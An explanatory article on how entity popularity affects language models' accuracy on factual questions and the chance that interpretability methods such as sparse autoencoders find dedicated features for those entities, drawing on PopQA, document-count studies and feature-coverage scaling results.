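# Entity popularity, answer accuracy and feature recovery in language models

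## The two measurements: answers about entities and features for entities

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of text, and in doing so it learns many facts about entities such as people, places, works and organisations. Researchers study this knowledge in two ways. Some ask the model questions and mark its answers. Others, working in a field called interpretability, search the numbers the network computes for something that represents a particular entity. Both results depend on how well known the entity is, but the entities a model answers questions about correctly are not necessarily the ones for which researchers find a representation.

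*Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the relation "plays the instrument" with Miles Davis (trumpet) and Carol Jantsch (tuba). The paper did not measure how famous either musician is, though Davis is plainly better known. We can ask whether a model answers correctly about each musician, and whether a researcher can find a feature for each. A feature is a unit or direction inside the network with an interpretable meaning. One would expect both answers to be yes for Davis, but neither is obvious for Jantsch, and a yes to one question does not settle the other.

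### Marking the answers

In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022) ask a model short questions without giving it any documents to consult, and count a reply as correct if any part of it exactly matches an accepted answer. Their benchmark, PopQA, uses monthly Wikipedia page views as a proxy for an entity's popularity. Corpus frequency, the number of times an entity appears in the training text, is closer to what the model learned from, but it takes a lot of work to count, and some developers keep the text private. Both measures have a long tail, with a few entities accounting for a large share of the total and a great many accounting for very little each. Models answer less accurately about entities in the tail. *With Argus Eyes* (2026) summarizes earlier findings as showing that accuracy rises with the number of training documents that support a fact.

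A model can answer correctly without knowing the fact. Mallen and colleagues point out that it can guess a nationality from the form of a name, and that where a relation has few possible answers it often gives the most common one, such as "red" for a colour. Producing "tuba" for Jantsch is therefore stronger evidence of knowledge than getting her nationality right. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, count an entity as known if the model gets at least two attributes right and as unknown if it gets every one wrong, and they discard the rest. They admit that this will mislabel some entities in both directions, since a model may guess well or may know facts that were not tested. Reliable answering is a stricter standard that requires correct answers across several relations and wordings for one entity, above a stated threshold and above what guessing would give.

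### Tokens, the residual stream and neurons

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words; an unusual surname like Jantsch probably breaks into several. At each token position the model keeps a vector (a list of numbers), and each layer uses that vector to compute an update, which it adds to the vector. This running sum is the residual stream. Attention heads carry information from one position to another, while multilayer perceptrons, or MLPs, process each position separately. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (Yona, Barzilay and colleagues, 2026) defines an MLP neuron as a pair of vectors, one that detects a pattern in the stream and one that writes an output back to it.

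Researchers looking for entity features usually examine the last token of the name. Hernandez and colleagues, drawing on earlier work, explain that the layers gradually add information to the vector at that position, so that about halfway through the computation it holds what is needed to predict a fact about the subject.

Most neurons do not correspond to a single entity. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) inspected 50 random neurons in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and found that they typically fired in several unrelated contexts. Two hypotheses would account for this. The linear representation hypothesis holds that a network represents a meaningful concept as a direction in its activation space. The superposition hypothesis adds that networks represent more concepts than they have dimensions by using almost perpendicular directions, which far outnumber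 the dimensions in a high-dimensional space. If both are true, a model may represent Miles Davis as a direction that doesn't line up with any single neuron.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that researchers train to find such directions. It takes a vector $\mathbf{x}$ from the model and tries to rebuild it from a few entries in a very large dictionary. Each entry is a latent. In the version that Templeton and colleagues use, the encoder computes the strength of latent $i$ as

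$$a_i = \max(0,\; \mathbf{e}_i\cdot\mathbf{x} + c_i)$$

where the vector $\mathbf{e}_i$ and the number $c_i$ are learned, and the maximum replaces negative values with zero (a step known as a ReLU). The reconstruction is a weighted sum of decoder directions, plus a constant:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = a_1\mathbf{d}_1 + a_2\mathbf{d}_2 + \dots + a_F\mathbf{d}_F + \mathbf{b}$$

Here $F$ is the number of latents, $\mathbf{d}_i$ is the decoder direction that latent $i$ contributes, and $\mathbf{b}$ is the constant. Training minimises the average, over many vectors $\mathbf{x}$, of

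$$\|\hat{\mathbf{x}}-\mathbf{x}\|^2 + \lambda\,\big(a_1\|\mathbf{d}_1\| + a_2\|\mathbf{d}_2\| + \dots + a_F\|\mathbf{d}_F\|\big)$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes each active latent in proportion to its strength, weighted by $\lambda$. The penalty is also multiplied by the length of the latent's decoder vector, since otherwise the SAE could lower it by using tiny activations and very long decoder vectors. Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million latents. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on a given token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

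Other designs enforce sparsity differently. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, keep only the $k$ strongest latents on each token and drop the penalty. The SAEs that Ferrando and colleagues use give each latent its own learned threshold, below which the latent stays at zero.

Giving an entity its own latent can reduce the sparsity penalty. Suppose that the name Miles Davis adds a vector of length 3 to the stream, and that this vector lies midway between two perpendicular dictionary directions of length 1, "jazz musician" and "trumpet player". Rebuilding the vector from those two takes a strength of $3/\sqrt{2} \approx 2.12$ from each, so the penalty is about $4.24\lambda$. A latent that points straight along the Davis vector can rebuild it with a penalty of $3\lambda$, which is $1.24\lambda$ less each time the name appears. Because the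 loss is averaged over all training tokens, the total reduction is proportional to how often the name appears. With a limited number of latents, training therefore favors giving one to Davis over Jantsch. Templeton and colleagues did find features more often for concepts that are frequent in the training data.

An SAE can learn a dedicated latent for Miles Davis even if the model doesn't treat him as a unit. By the same arithmetic, if the model built its representation of him from "jazz musician" and "trumpet player", and the two coincided mainly on his name, merging them would still lower the SAE's loss by $1.24\lambda$. A dedicated latent is therefore evidence of a recurring pattern. Switching it off can show whether its direction matters to the output, but not whether the model computes with that direction as a unit.

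### Four meanings of "a feature for an entity"

The phrase covers at least four different things, and some apparent disagreements between answers and features come from swapping one for another.

An entity-specific feature mainly represents one entity. Templeton and colleagues gave Sonnet the prompt "The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is", which it correctly completes with "Sacramento". They then set each active latent to zero in turn and measured how much the model's preference for Sacramento over Albany changed. A Kobe Bryant latent was among the five with the largest effect, though they call the example somewhat cherry-picked. Entity-specific features can also be found without an SAE. Yona and colleagues look for entity cells, which are single neurons that respond consistently to one entity across varied prompts. In layer 2 of the open model Qwen2.5-7B, they found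 one for Barack Obama, and they found the same neuron for most misspellings of his name.

The Bryant prompt also activated latents for California, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers. When Bryant is the subject, these are attribute features, because they represent things connected with many other people as well as him. Similarly, a feature for "is in France" would be an attribute feature for Paris, Lyon and the Louvre. The classification depends on the subject, so the California latent becomes a candidate entity-specific feature when the subject is California. It is an unusual candidate, though, because it fires most strongly on text after "California" rather than on the word itself.

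Entity-recognition latents separate entities the model has stored facts about from those it has not. Ferrando and colleagues found them in Google's Gemma 2 models by calculating the difference between the share of known entities and the share of unknown entities on which each latent fires. One latent fires for LeBron James, San Francisco and *12 Angry Men*. Another fires for "Wilson Brown", a basketball player they invented. If the first latent fired on Carol Jantsch, that would suggest the model has stored something about her, but it would not distinguish her from LeBron James.

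Then there is the linear map for a relation. Hernandez and colleagues approximate the step from subject to answer as

$$\mathrm{LRE}(\mathbf{s}) = W_r\mathbf{s} + b_r$$

where $\mathbf{s}$ is the model's vector for the subject at an intermediate layer, and the output is a late-layer vector from which one can read off the answer. (In practice they also scale $W_r$ by a constant, because the raw estimate is too weak.) The matrix $W_r$ and the constant $b_r$ belong to the relation $r$. The same pair should take Davis to "trumpet" and Jantsch to "tuba", so finding the map says nothing about whether either musician has a feature. Nor does a model need such a map in order to answer: they found one that reproduced the model's predictions for most subjects in only 48% of the 47 relations they tried.

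Features that anticipate a word can also be mistaken for features for an entity. The labelling instructions in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) separate a feature for X itself from a "say X" feature, which fires on the small words just before X is expected. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) sorts features similarly. One of its examples reaches 8.8 on "iPhone" and only 0.6 on "Apple", as a feature tied to the product should. A "say iPhone" feature could be active in text that never mentions the iPhone. Likewise, a "say trumpet" feature that reliably fires after Miles Davis's name is not evidence of a feature for him.

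### The four possible cases

With "feature" restricted to entity-specific features, each entity falls into one of four cases.

| Case | What it would suggest | What else could produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Answer and feature | The model has facts about the entity, and the feature may be part of how it reaches them | The feature may play no part in the answer |
| Answer only | The model holds the facts in a form the search does not isolate, such as a combination of broader features | Lucky guesses; a dictionary that is too small; a search in the wrong layer |
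| Feature only | The model picks out the entity but cannot get from there to the facts | Questions that miss what the model does know; a feature with a broader meaning than its label |
| Neither | The model has learned little about the entity | Both tests may be too weak |

Kobe Bryant belongs in the first row, and the zeroing experiment gives some reason to think that the feature contributes to the answer. Templeton and colleagues provide an example for the second row, the London boroughs. Sonnet could list all of them, but even the largest dictionary had features for only about 60%. Listing the boroughs takes less knowledge than answering questions about each one, although Sonnet could also name tens of streets in many of them.

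The third row is possible because a feature has to connect to something. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) gives an illustration in which connections between features take a model from "Michael Jordan plays" to "basketball". A model could have the first feature but lack a usable connection. Yona and colleagues report results that seem to fit this case. They asked the model two questions about each of 131 entities with a cell that passed their causal check. The correct answer's first token was among the model's five most likely continuations for 109 of the 262 questions, leaving 153 misses. However, two questions per entity are weak evidence that a model *cannot* answer questions about that entity.

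Wilson Brown presumably belongs in the last row, because there are no facts about him to learn. The unknown-entity latent still fires on his name, so "no feature" in his case means only that he has no entity-specific feature.

### When a search finds nothing

"No feature found" means only that a particular method did not find one. To look for a feature for Richard Feynman, Templeton and colleagues run the model on "The physicist Richard Feynman" and take the five latents most active on the final token. Sonnet writes an explanation of what each latent responds to, and a human rater judges whether any explanation singles out Feynman. This method can miss a real feature that ranks below the top five, sits in another layer (these SAEs cover only the middle of the model), or has too vague an explanation.

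Small differences in wording can also change the rater's decision. An explanation that mentions mid-20th-century physicists "such as" Feynman does not count, while one that reads "especially Richard Feynman" barely counts. Under the looser instructions in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, the label or its elaboration should include a specific name even if that name recurs in only a minority of the examples. The same latent could therefore count for Feynman under these instructions but not under the rater's rule.

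Even if the search is flawless and the dictionary has no latent for the entity, the model's activations may still contain information about it. Templeton and colleagues note that a latent for "large non-capital city" and another for "in New York state" would together specify New York City. Some of the information may also lie in the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct, which is up to 35% of the variance in their case. They think they are quite likely orders of magnitude short of finding all the features in Sonnet.

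Gao and colleagues fit a one-variable classifier to every latent and record how well the best one predicts a yes-or-no label, over 61 such tasks. This method avoids ranking and written explanations and takes little compute, but they say it relies on strong assumptions about which features are natural. For example, a city that the dictionary represents with two latents would score badly.

Neurons do not provide a neutral check on whether a model has a feature for an entity. Yona and colleagues rank neurons one at a time, and they accept that this may miss an entity whose representation several neurons share. Templeton and colleagues compared a random subset of their latents with every neuron in the preceding layers, and for 82% of those latents the most correlated neuron had a correlation of 0.3 or less. A search for entity cells and a search for SAE latents could therefore give quite different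 lists of entities for the same model.

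## How answer accuracy changes with entity popularity

The popularity–accuracy curve plots the share of entity questions that a model answers correctly against how well known the entities are. Drawing it requires many questions about obscure entities, which PopQA provides. Common question sets such as Natural Questions mostly cover famous entities.

### How PopQA works

Mallen and colleagues took their facts from Wikidata, a public database that stores each fact as a triple of subject, relation and object. For a film, the relation might be "director" and the object the director's name. They sampled triples at random from 16 relations but made well-known subjects more likely to be chosen, because obscure subjects would otherwise have dominated the sample. For this step, they measured fame by counting how often the subject's name appeared in an 800 MB sample of web text. They took at most 2,000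 triples from any one relation and ended up with about 14,000 questions. Their sampling choices determined the mix of famous and obscure subjects, and a different mix would change a model's overall PopQA score.

A hand-written template turns each triple into a question, such as "Who was the director of" followed by the film's title. Other templates ask for a person's occupation or birthplace, or for the country a place is in. When Wikidata lists several objects for the same subject and relation, any of them counts as correct. This probably favours famous subjects a little, since Wikidata is likely to list more occupations for a celebrity than for a little-known person, so more answers would count as correct.

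The prompt for each open model included 15 worked examples before the question, one from each of the relations not being tested. The examples therefore could not show the model which answers were most common for the tested relation, such as which sports come up most often. The GPT-3 prompts had no examples because including them would have cost over $3,000. Comparisons between GPT-3 and the smaller models therefore mix the effect of size with the effect of the prompt.

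Mallen and colleagues ran the same tests on EntityQuestions, an older dataset of questions also built from Wikidata triples, but with entity frequency estimated from Wikipedia hyperlinks. Most of its questions concern less popular subjects. The dataset does not record which Wikidata entry each question is about, so they kept only the 82% of questions whose subject matched a single entry.

### The original results

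The study tested ten models, from open ones with 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) to two versions of GPT-3. All are several generations old, so their scores are now a historical baseline. GPT-3 answered 35% of PopQA correctly, and the open model GPT-NeoX 20B answered 25%. In almost every relation, accuracy rose with the subject's page views. The correlation was about 0.1 for the smallest GPT-Neo model and about 0.4 for the GPT-3 version davinci-003, so accuracy was more closely related to popularity in the stronger model.

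GPT-NeoX 20B scored 16% and davinci-003 scored 19% on the 4,000 least popular questions. *When Not to Trust Language Models* gives the smaller GPT-J 6B's score on these questions as 16% in its introduction and 15% in its results section. The overall scores imply that GPT-NeoX scored a little under 30% and davinci-003 about 40% on the remaining 10,000 or so questions. Davinci-003 therefore led GPT-NeoX by three points on the least popular questions and by about twelve points on the rest.

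Flawed questions, with ambiguous names or wrong answers in the database, are unlikely to be the main reason models do poorly on unpopular entities. In a second experiment, Mallen and colleagues used a search system to fetch one Wikipedia paragraph for each question and placed it in the prompt. With that help, a GPT-Neo model of only 2.7 billion parameters beat unaided davinci-003 on the 4,000 questions about the least popular entities. Many of these questions are therefore answerable, and davinci-003 lacked the facts needed to answer them.

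In another test, models wrote their own background passage before answering. This raised davinci-003's accuracy even though the passage added no outside information, so asking a question directly does not retrieve everything a model has stored. But accuracy on less popular subjects stayed low.

### Relations that a model can guess

How accuracy changes with popularity depends on the relation. Accuracy rises with popularity for "director", but for "country" it is high at all popularity levels and shows no trend in any of the models. Mallen and colleagues noticed that accuracy is often high for relations where it is only weakly linked to popularity, such as country and sport. Accuracy is low for occupation, author and director, and in the larger models it is strongly linked to popularity.

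They attribute this to models guessing from names or giving the most common answer, which often works for questions about which country a village is in or which sport a player plays, but rarely for questions about who directed a film. Some of the 15–19% accuracy in the tail therefore probably comes from guessing.

Many of the obscure "capital" questions in EntityQuestions contain the answer in the subject's name. For example, the capital of the canton of Marseille-Belsunce is Marseille. Accuracy is high for these questions, falls for subjects of moderate popularity and rises again for famous ones, so the curve is U-shaped. A correlation coefficient assumes a straight line, so its sign depends on which part of the popularity range supplies most of the questions. For "capital" questions, the correlation was fairly high on PopQA and negative on EntityQuestions.

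A guessing baseline would separate the two sources of correct answers. Suppose that at some level of popularity a model knows a share $k$ of the facts, and that it guesses correctly on a share $g$ of the rest. Its accuracy $A$ is then

$$A = k + (1-k)\,g \qquad\text{so that}\qquad k = \frac{A-g}{1-g}$$

This assumes that the model always answers correctly when it knows the fact. In an invented example, if the chance of guessing correctly, $g$, is 0.6 for "country" at every level of popularity, and the share of known facts rises from 10% for obscure places to 50% for famous ones, accuracy rises from 64% to 80%. The 40-point difference in knowledge produces only a 16-point difference in accuracy because the model would have guessed 60% of the additional known facts correctly anyway.

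The distortion is worse if guessing gets harder as subjects become more famous. If accuracy is flat at 70%, but $g$ is 0.6 for obscure places and 0.4 for famous ones, the share of known facts is 25% for obscure places and 50% for famous ones. Accuracy for "country" can therefore stay flat even if the share of known facts doubles between obscure and famous places. For "director", $g$ is presumably close to zero, so measured accuracy nearly equals the share of known facts.

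Mallen and colleagues inferred guessing from the pattern across relations and from earlier work on names, but did not subtract a baseline from their curves. One could estimate part of $g$ from the accuracy of always giving the relation's most common answer. That estimate would miss guesses based on clues in the name, which one could test for by asking about invented places with realistic names. PopQA samples facts rather than entities, so each point on its curve averages over many subjects and does not show how many of them the model answers about reliably.

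### Counting the documents behind a fact

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, measured popularity from training text rather than page views. They ran an entity linker, a program that works out which database entry a name in a text refers to, over 2.1 terabytes of text, including the training data for two families of open models, GPT-Neo and BLOOM. This took about three weeks on a 128-core machine and produced a list of the documents that mention each entity.

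They then linked the entities in two question sets, TriviaQA and Natural Questions. For the question "In what city was the poet Dante born?", the question entity is Dante and the answer entity is Florence, and any document that mentions both counts as relevant. The number of relevant documents is the fact's co-occurrence count. A document can mention Dante and Florence without saying that he was born there. To see how often this happens, they read one relevant document for each of 300 TriviaQA questions. A third of the documents contained enough to answer the question, another 27% contained related information, and the remaining 40% did not help.

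Accuracy rises closely with the number of relevant documents. The largest BLOOM model, with 176 billion parameters, answered 25% of TriviaQA questions correctly at around 10 relevant documents and more than 55% at around 10,000, a gain of about ten percentage points for every tenfold increase. The curve has no point at zero because Kandpal and colleagues discarded questions without any relevant documents as probable linking errors. It therefore lacks a natural baseline for guessing, which is how often a model answers correctly when the fact is missing from its training data.

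The number of documents that mention only the question entity, or only the answer entity, also predicts accuracy over the full set of questions. But neither count predicts accuracy among questions whose two entities appear together in fewer than five documents. A model trained on hundreds of documents about Carol Jantsch could still get her birthplace wrong if almost none of them mention it.

Questions about rare facts don't appear to be harder in themselves, so difficulty probably doesn't explain why models answer them less accurately. Human annotators given the relevant Wikipedia page did best on the questions with the fewest relevant training documents. GPT-Neo models showed roughly the same pattern when Kandpal and colleagues included the paragraph with the answer in the prompt.

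One experiment tested whether having more relevant documents in the training data causes higher accuracy by comparing two models. The first had 4.8 billion parameters and was trained on C4, a 305 GB collection of web text. The second was trained on C4 after the removal of every document relevant to a sample of TriviaQA questions, about 30% of the collection. The sample contained 100 questions from each tenfold range in the number of relevant documents. On questions that originally had many relevant documents, the second model did much worse than the first. On questions that had few, both models did badly and the gap was small.

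This is good evidence that the documents matter, but the second model also trained for 30% fewer steps, which made it slightly worse in general. A third model, trained after a random deletion of the same size, would have shown how much of the drop came from the shorter training. The experiment also compared only all of the relevant documents with none of them. It did not test the effect of cutting a fact's documents from 10,000 to 100, so the evidence for the gradual slope is still correlational.

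### Model size and the tail

Mallen and colleagues conclude that larger models lower the popularity at which answers become reliable, but that no practical size will push this threshold far into the tail. Kandpal and colleagues describe scale as highly beneficial for rare facts. The disagreement is smaller than it sounds. On Natural Questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents, they found that BLOOM's accuracy rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the parameter count. Each tenfold increase in size therefore buys the same modest gain. Extending the line, they estimate that matching human accuracy would take more than $10^{18}$ parameters, nearly seven orders of magnitude beyond the largest BLOOM model. (Their introduction mentions one quadrillion, or $10^{15}$, which shows how rough such estimates are.)

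An extrapolation of this kind holds everything but size fixed, and developers have changed a great deal else since. Fan, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Math and Code*, tested six newer open models on PopQA without any documents to consult:

| Model | Parameters (billions) | PopQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3 | 18.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 4 | 17.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8 | 32.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 8 | 21.5% |
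| OLMo-2-13B | 13 | 26.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 14 | 18.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B comes within about three points of the old GPT-3 result with roughly a twentieth of the parameters, and it beats both larger models in the table. Qwen3-14B does worse than Qwen3-8B. The marking rules and prompts differ from the original study, so a gap of three points means little, but parameter count alone does not determine where a model falls on the curve. Part of the spread may come from differences in how readily models say "I don't know", which the prompt allows but the marking rules count as wrong.

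### Results from 2026

Fan and colleagues report how much further training changed these models' accuracy in each popularity quarter of PopQA, but not the accuracy itself. Their method rewards a model for correct final answers and for sentences whose subject and object often appear near each other in Wikipedia. Averaged over the six models, accuracy rose by 7.0 percentage points in the least popular quarter, 5.2 and 7.6 in the two middle quarters, and 12.3 in the most popular one. The training therefore raised accuracy by 5.3 points more in the most popular quarter than in the least popular.

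The 6,621 training questions came from other datasets, so they are very unlikely to have taught the models thousands of new PopQA facts. More likely, the training helped the models recall facts they had already stored, even about obscure subjects. The models may also have gained by guessing more often, since the training penalized "I don't know" as much as a wrong answer. That penalty alone explains little of the gain for Llama-3.2-3B, which improved by 7.7 points with the full method but only 1.6 when Fan and colleagues kept the penalty and removed the Wikipedia reward. However, the Wikipedia reward could also encourage better guesses, because it favours answers that often appear alongside the subject.

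They also checked 700 sentences that Llama-3.1-8B wrote in its answers. When the subject and object of a sentence never appeared near each other in Wikipedia, 24% of the sentences were correct, compared with 81% when the two appeared together at least 20 times. These figures can't be used to extend the curve for relevant documents down to zero, because they are based on counts for the pairs the model wrote, and a false claim will often pair names that no document mentions together. They do show that a model can be right about a pair with no recorded co-occurrence. The model may have read the fact outside Wikipedia or guessed it, or the count may have missed a co-occurrence.

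*Beyond Questions* (Giordano and Razniewski, 2026) tests a more recent commercial model. Instead of asking set questions, it gives the model an entity's name and asks it to list every fact it can. Another model then compares these statements with a reference collection made up of the entity's Wikipedia article and up to 20 web documents. Precision is the share of the model's statements that the reference supports. Recall is the share of the reference's facts that the model's statements cover. The paper measures popularity by the number of Wikidata statements about an entity, and samples 200 entities from each of three popularity ranges.

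| Model | Measure | Under 20 statements | 20–49 statements | 50 or more statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Recall | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.472 |
| GPT-5.4 | Precision | 0.69 | 0.642 | 0.622 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Recall | 0.354 | 0.368 | 0.472 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Precision | 0.374 | 0.428 | 0.480 |
| Llama 4 Scout | Recall | 0.092 | 0.092 | 0.086 |
| Llama 4 Scout | Precision | 0.464 | 0.430 | 0.434 |

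For GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2, recall is nearly flat over the first two popularity ranges and then jumps. Giordano and Razniewski checked 500 sampled triples for each figure, which gives a standard error of about 0.02, so the jump is too large to be sampling noise. The flat part is weak evidence about the tail, because the sample excluded really obscure entities. Every entity had at least 10 Wikidata statements and a Wikipedia article of at least 2,000 characters, and a separate model had screened out entities that it rated as uninformative or ambiguous.

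The prompt may account for some of the jump. It includes guidance that very popular subjects may have 50 to 100 facts or more and less popular ones only 5 or 10, which encourages longer answers about famous entities. However, a popular entity probably has more reference facts, so equal recall would mean that the model stated more facts about it. GPT-5.4 may well have learned more about entities in the middle range than about those in the lowest, even though recall is 0.34 for both.

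GPT-5.4 may not be making more mistakes about famous entities, even though its precision falls. A statement counts against precision if the reference doesn't support it, even if it is true. In the main experiment, which covered 20 models, the references contradicted only 7% of the statements and neither supported nor contradicted about 44%. There is more to say about a famous entity, so 20 web documents probably cover a smaller share of it.

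Recall also depends on how readily a model gives the facts it has learned. Giordano and Razniewski raised Claude Opus 4.6's recall from 17% to 31% by increasing only the reasoning effort setting. The model returned nothing for 90 of 500 entities at low effort and for 15 at high effort. GPT-5.4 returned an empty list for 32 of 100 people, which they suspect reflects abstention rather than missing knowledge. A direct question might have produced an answer in many of these cases. Models can also answer too readily. When asked about 100 entities that do not exist, GPT-5.4 made up facts for 22 of them and Llama 4 Scout for 91.

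Another benchmark from the same year, *KGHaluBench* (Robertson, Liang and colleagues, 2026), combines seven statistics into a popularity measure, including page views and the length of the Wikipedia page, and weights each by how well it predicts that models will answer correctly. This suits the measure's purpose, which is to adjust scores for the difficulty of the questions. But using the measure as the horizontal axis of a popularity–accuracy curve would be circular, because part of the curve's slope would come from the weights.

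Newer models state more of what the references contain. On 200 entities, Giordano and Razniewski found that the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose from 0.192 for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 0.507 for GPT-5.5. It dropped in between, to 0.232 for GPT-5 and 0.284 for GPT-5.2, mainly because those models stated fewer facts. Giordano and Razniewski did not break these scores down by popularity, so the improvement could be for popular entities, obscure ones, or both.

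## How the chance of finding a feature changes with frequency

Templeton and colleagues measured how feature coverage in Claude 3 Sonnet varies with how often concepts appear in text. Feature coverage is the share of a set of concepts for which a search finds a dedicated feature. The resulting curve is the interpretability counterpart of the popularity–accuracy curve. Most of the concepts were kinds of thing, such as animals, but some were cities, so the curve is also a rough guide to entities.

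### The test on Claude 3 Sonnet

The search was the same as for Richard Feynman, with a human rater judging the explanations of the five most active latents. The rater also accepted explanations specific to only part of the concept, so a latent for one district could count for the whole city. This probably makes famous cities more likely to count as found, because larger dictionaries split them into more latents. A single San Francisco latent in the 1-million dictionary splits into two in the 4-million dictionary and eleven in the 34-million one.

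Chemical elements that appear often in the text almost always had a latent, and those that appear rarely or not at all did not. Templeton and colleagues then measured the relationship in four categories: elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. They used 100 to 200 concepts in each category and chose single-word names that have few other common meanings and vary widely in frequency.

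To measure frequency, the researchers counted how often each name appeared with a space on either side in a stand-in for the SAE's training text. The count for the element lead is too high because it includes the verb. The same rule presumably misses any name followed by a comma or full stop. The frequencies span several powers of ten, so a count that is wrong by a factor of two moves a concept only a short way along the frequency axis.

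The test may also count too many latents as features for a concept. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* raises concerns about naming latents after the text that activates them most strongly, and claims that most of the time the "Golden Gate Bridge" latent is active, the text has nothing to do with the bridge. A latent can therefore pass the rater's test because of its explanation without being specific to the entity.

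### One threshold for three dictionaries

In all three dictionaries, coverage rises with frequency, and larger dictionaries cover rarer concepts. A concept has an even chance of having a latent when its frequency is slightly below one divided by the number of alive latents, and this frequency is similar in all four categories. Templeton and colleagues counted a latent as dead if it never fired on a sample of 10 million tokens.

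| Dictionary size | Dead latents | Alive latents | One divided by alive latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 2% | about 1.0 million | 1 in 1.0 million tokens |
| 4 million | 35% | about 2.7 million | 1 in 2.7 million tokens |
| 34 million | 65% | about 12 million | 1 in 12 million tokens |

The largest dictionary has 32 times as many latents as the smallest but only about 11 times as many alive ones, so its threshold is only about 11 times lower. If one multiplies each concept's frequency $f$ by the number of alive latents $N$, the three curves nearly coincide:

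$$\text{coverage} \approx S\big(\log(f \times N)\big)$$

Here $S$ is a sigmoid that rises from 0 to 1 and reaches one half where $f \times N$ is a little below 1. A concept that appears once in a million tokens is therefore about as likely to have a latent in the smallest dictionary as a concept that appears once in 12 million tokens is to have one in the largest.

The count of alive latents for the largest dictionary may be somewhat too low. If mentions were scattered at random, a name that appears on average once per 12 million tokens would be missing from a 10-million-token sample about 43% of the time. A working latent that fired only on that name would then count as dead. Many latents also fire on related text, which makes this mistake less likely.

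Templeton and colleagues extrapolate that a concept mentioned once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion alive latents. They add that if an SAE needs a fixed number of examples to learn a concept, the training text has to grow in proportion to the dictionary. Training computation depends on the product of dictionary size and text length, so learning concepts ten times rarer would take roughly a hundred times the computation.

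### Why the most frequent features get the latents

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, explain the link with frequency by treating SAE training as a problem of allocating latents. They assume that a model's activation is a sum of features, each present on only a small fraction of tokens, and that different features occupy perpendicular directions. They also assume that each latent serves only one feature. The average loss then splits into one term per feature:

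$$p_1L_1(n_1) + p_2L_2(n_2) + p_3L_3(n_3) + \dots \qquad\text{with}\qquad n_1+n_2+n_3+\dots = N$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of tokens on which feature $i$ is present, $n_i$ is the number of latents it gets, and $L_i(n_i)$ is the loss on the feature when it is present. In the best dictionary, the $n_i$ minimize the sum.

In the simplest case, every feature is either absent or present as a vector of length 1. If a feature has no latent, the SAE fails to rebuild it, which costs 1 in reconstruction error. If it has one latent, the reconstruction is perfect and the only cost is the sparsity penalty $\lambda$. Further latents bring no improvement. Giving feature $i$ a latent therefore lowers the average loss by

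$$p_i\,(1-\lambda)$$

The factor $1-\lambda$ is the same for every feature, so the gain depends only on frequency. If a dictionary had a latent for a rare feature and none for a more common one, moving that latent to the more common feature would lower the loss. The best dictionary of $N$ latents therefore covers the $N$ most frequent features.

This also suggests where the threshold should lie if features follow Zipf's law, a pattern common in language in which the $n$th most common item is about $1/n$ times as frequent as the most common one. If the most common feature is present on nearly every token, the $N$th feature, which is the last to get a latent, has a frequency of about $1/N$. Templeton and colleagues speculate that Zipf's law might explain their curve.

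The model predicts a sharp step, with every concept above the threshold covered and none below it, but the measured curve is a gradual S. Some of the difference must come from errors in the frequency counts and the raters' decisions. Features also differ in size, so frequency alone can't determine which concepts get latents. If feature $i$ has length $m_i$ instead of 1, a latent that rebuilds it perfectly lowers the loss by $p_i(m_i^2 - \lambda m_i)$. With $\lambda = 0.5$, a latent for a feature of length 2 lowers the loss six times as much per appearance as a latent for a feature of length 1, so the longer feature would get a latent first even if it appeared one-fifth as often.

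The derivation assumes that the language model has a separate feature for each concept. But as in the earlier Miles Davis example, an SAE can lower its loss by merging features that usually occur together, and Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that such effects violate their assumptions. Their model explains which features a dictionary learns, but it doesn't show that Sonnet has a feature for every concept on the list.

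### Features that absorb latents

A feature's values may spread over a manifold, a curve or surface that extends through several dimensions, rather than lie along a single direction. For example, a model might represent the time of year as a point on a circle. Michaud and colleagues trained small SAEs on points from a circle and found that the loss kept falling slightly as they added latents, up to several dozen. With more latents, each covered a shorter arc and so was active less often. Adding latents for the same circle can therefore lower the loss without any of them representing a new concept.

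They assume that the loss on a manifold falls as $n^{-\beta}$, where $n$ is the number of latents representing it, and that the frequency of the $i$th most common feature falls as $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$. If $\beta$ is larger than $\alpha$, the number of features covered grows in proportion to the dictionary size $N$. If $\beta$ is smaller, it grows only as $N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$, and the share of latents that cover a new feature shrinks towards zero.

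In one simulation with $\alpha = 0.5$, the most common feature was a manifold and all the others were simple on-off features. A dictionary of 100 million latents covered only 3 million features, because about 97 million of the latents went to the manifold. The manifold is so common that its 97-millionth latent lowers the loss about as much as the first latent for a feature five billion times rarer. If the frequency of the most common feature is set to 1, the last latent on the manifold lowers the loss by about $\beta n^{-(1+\beta)}$, and a latent for feature number $D$ lowers it by $D^{-1.5}$. With $\beta = 0.05$, $n$ = 97 million and $D$ = 3 million, both are about $2\times10^{-10}$.

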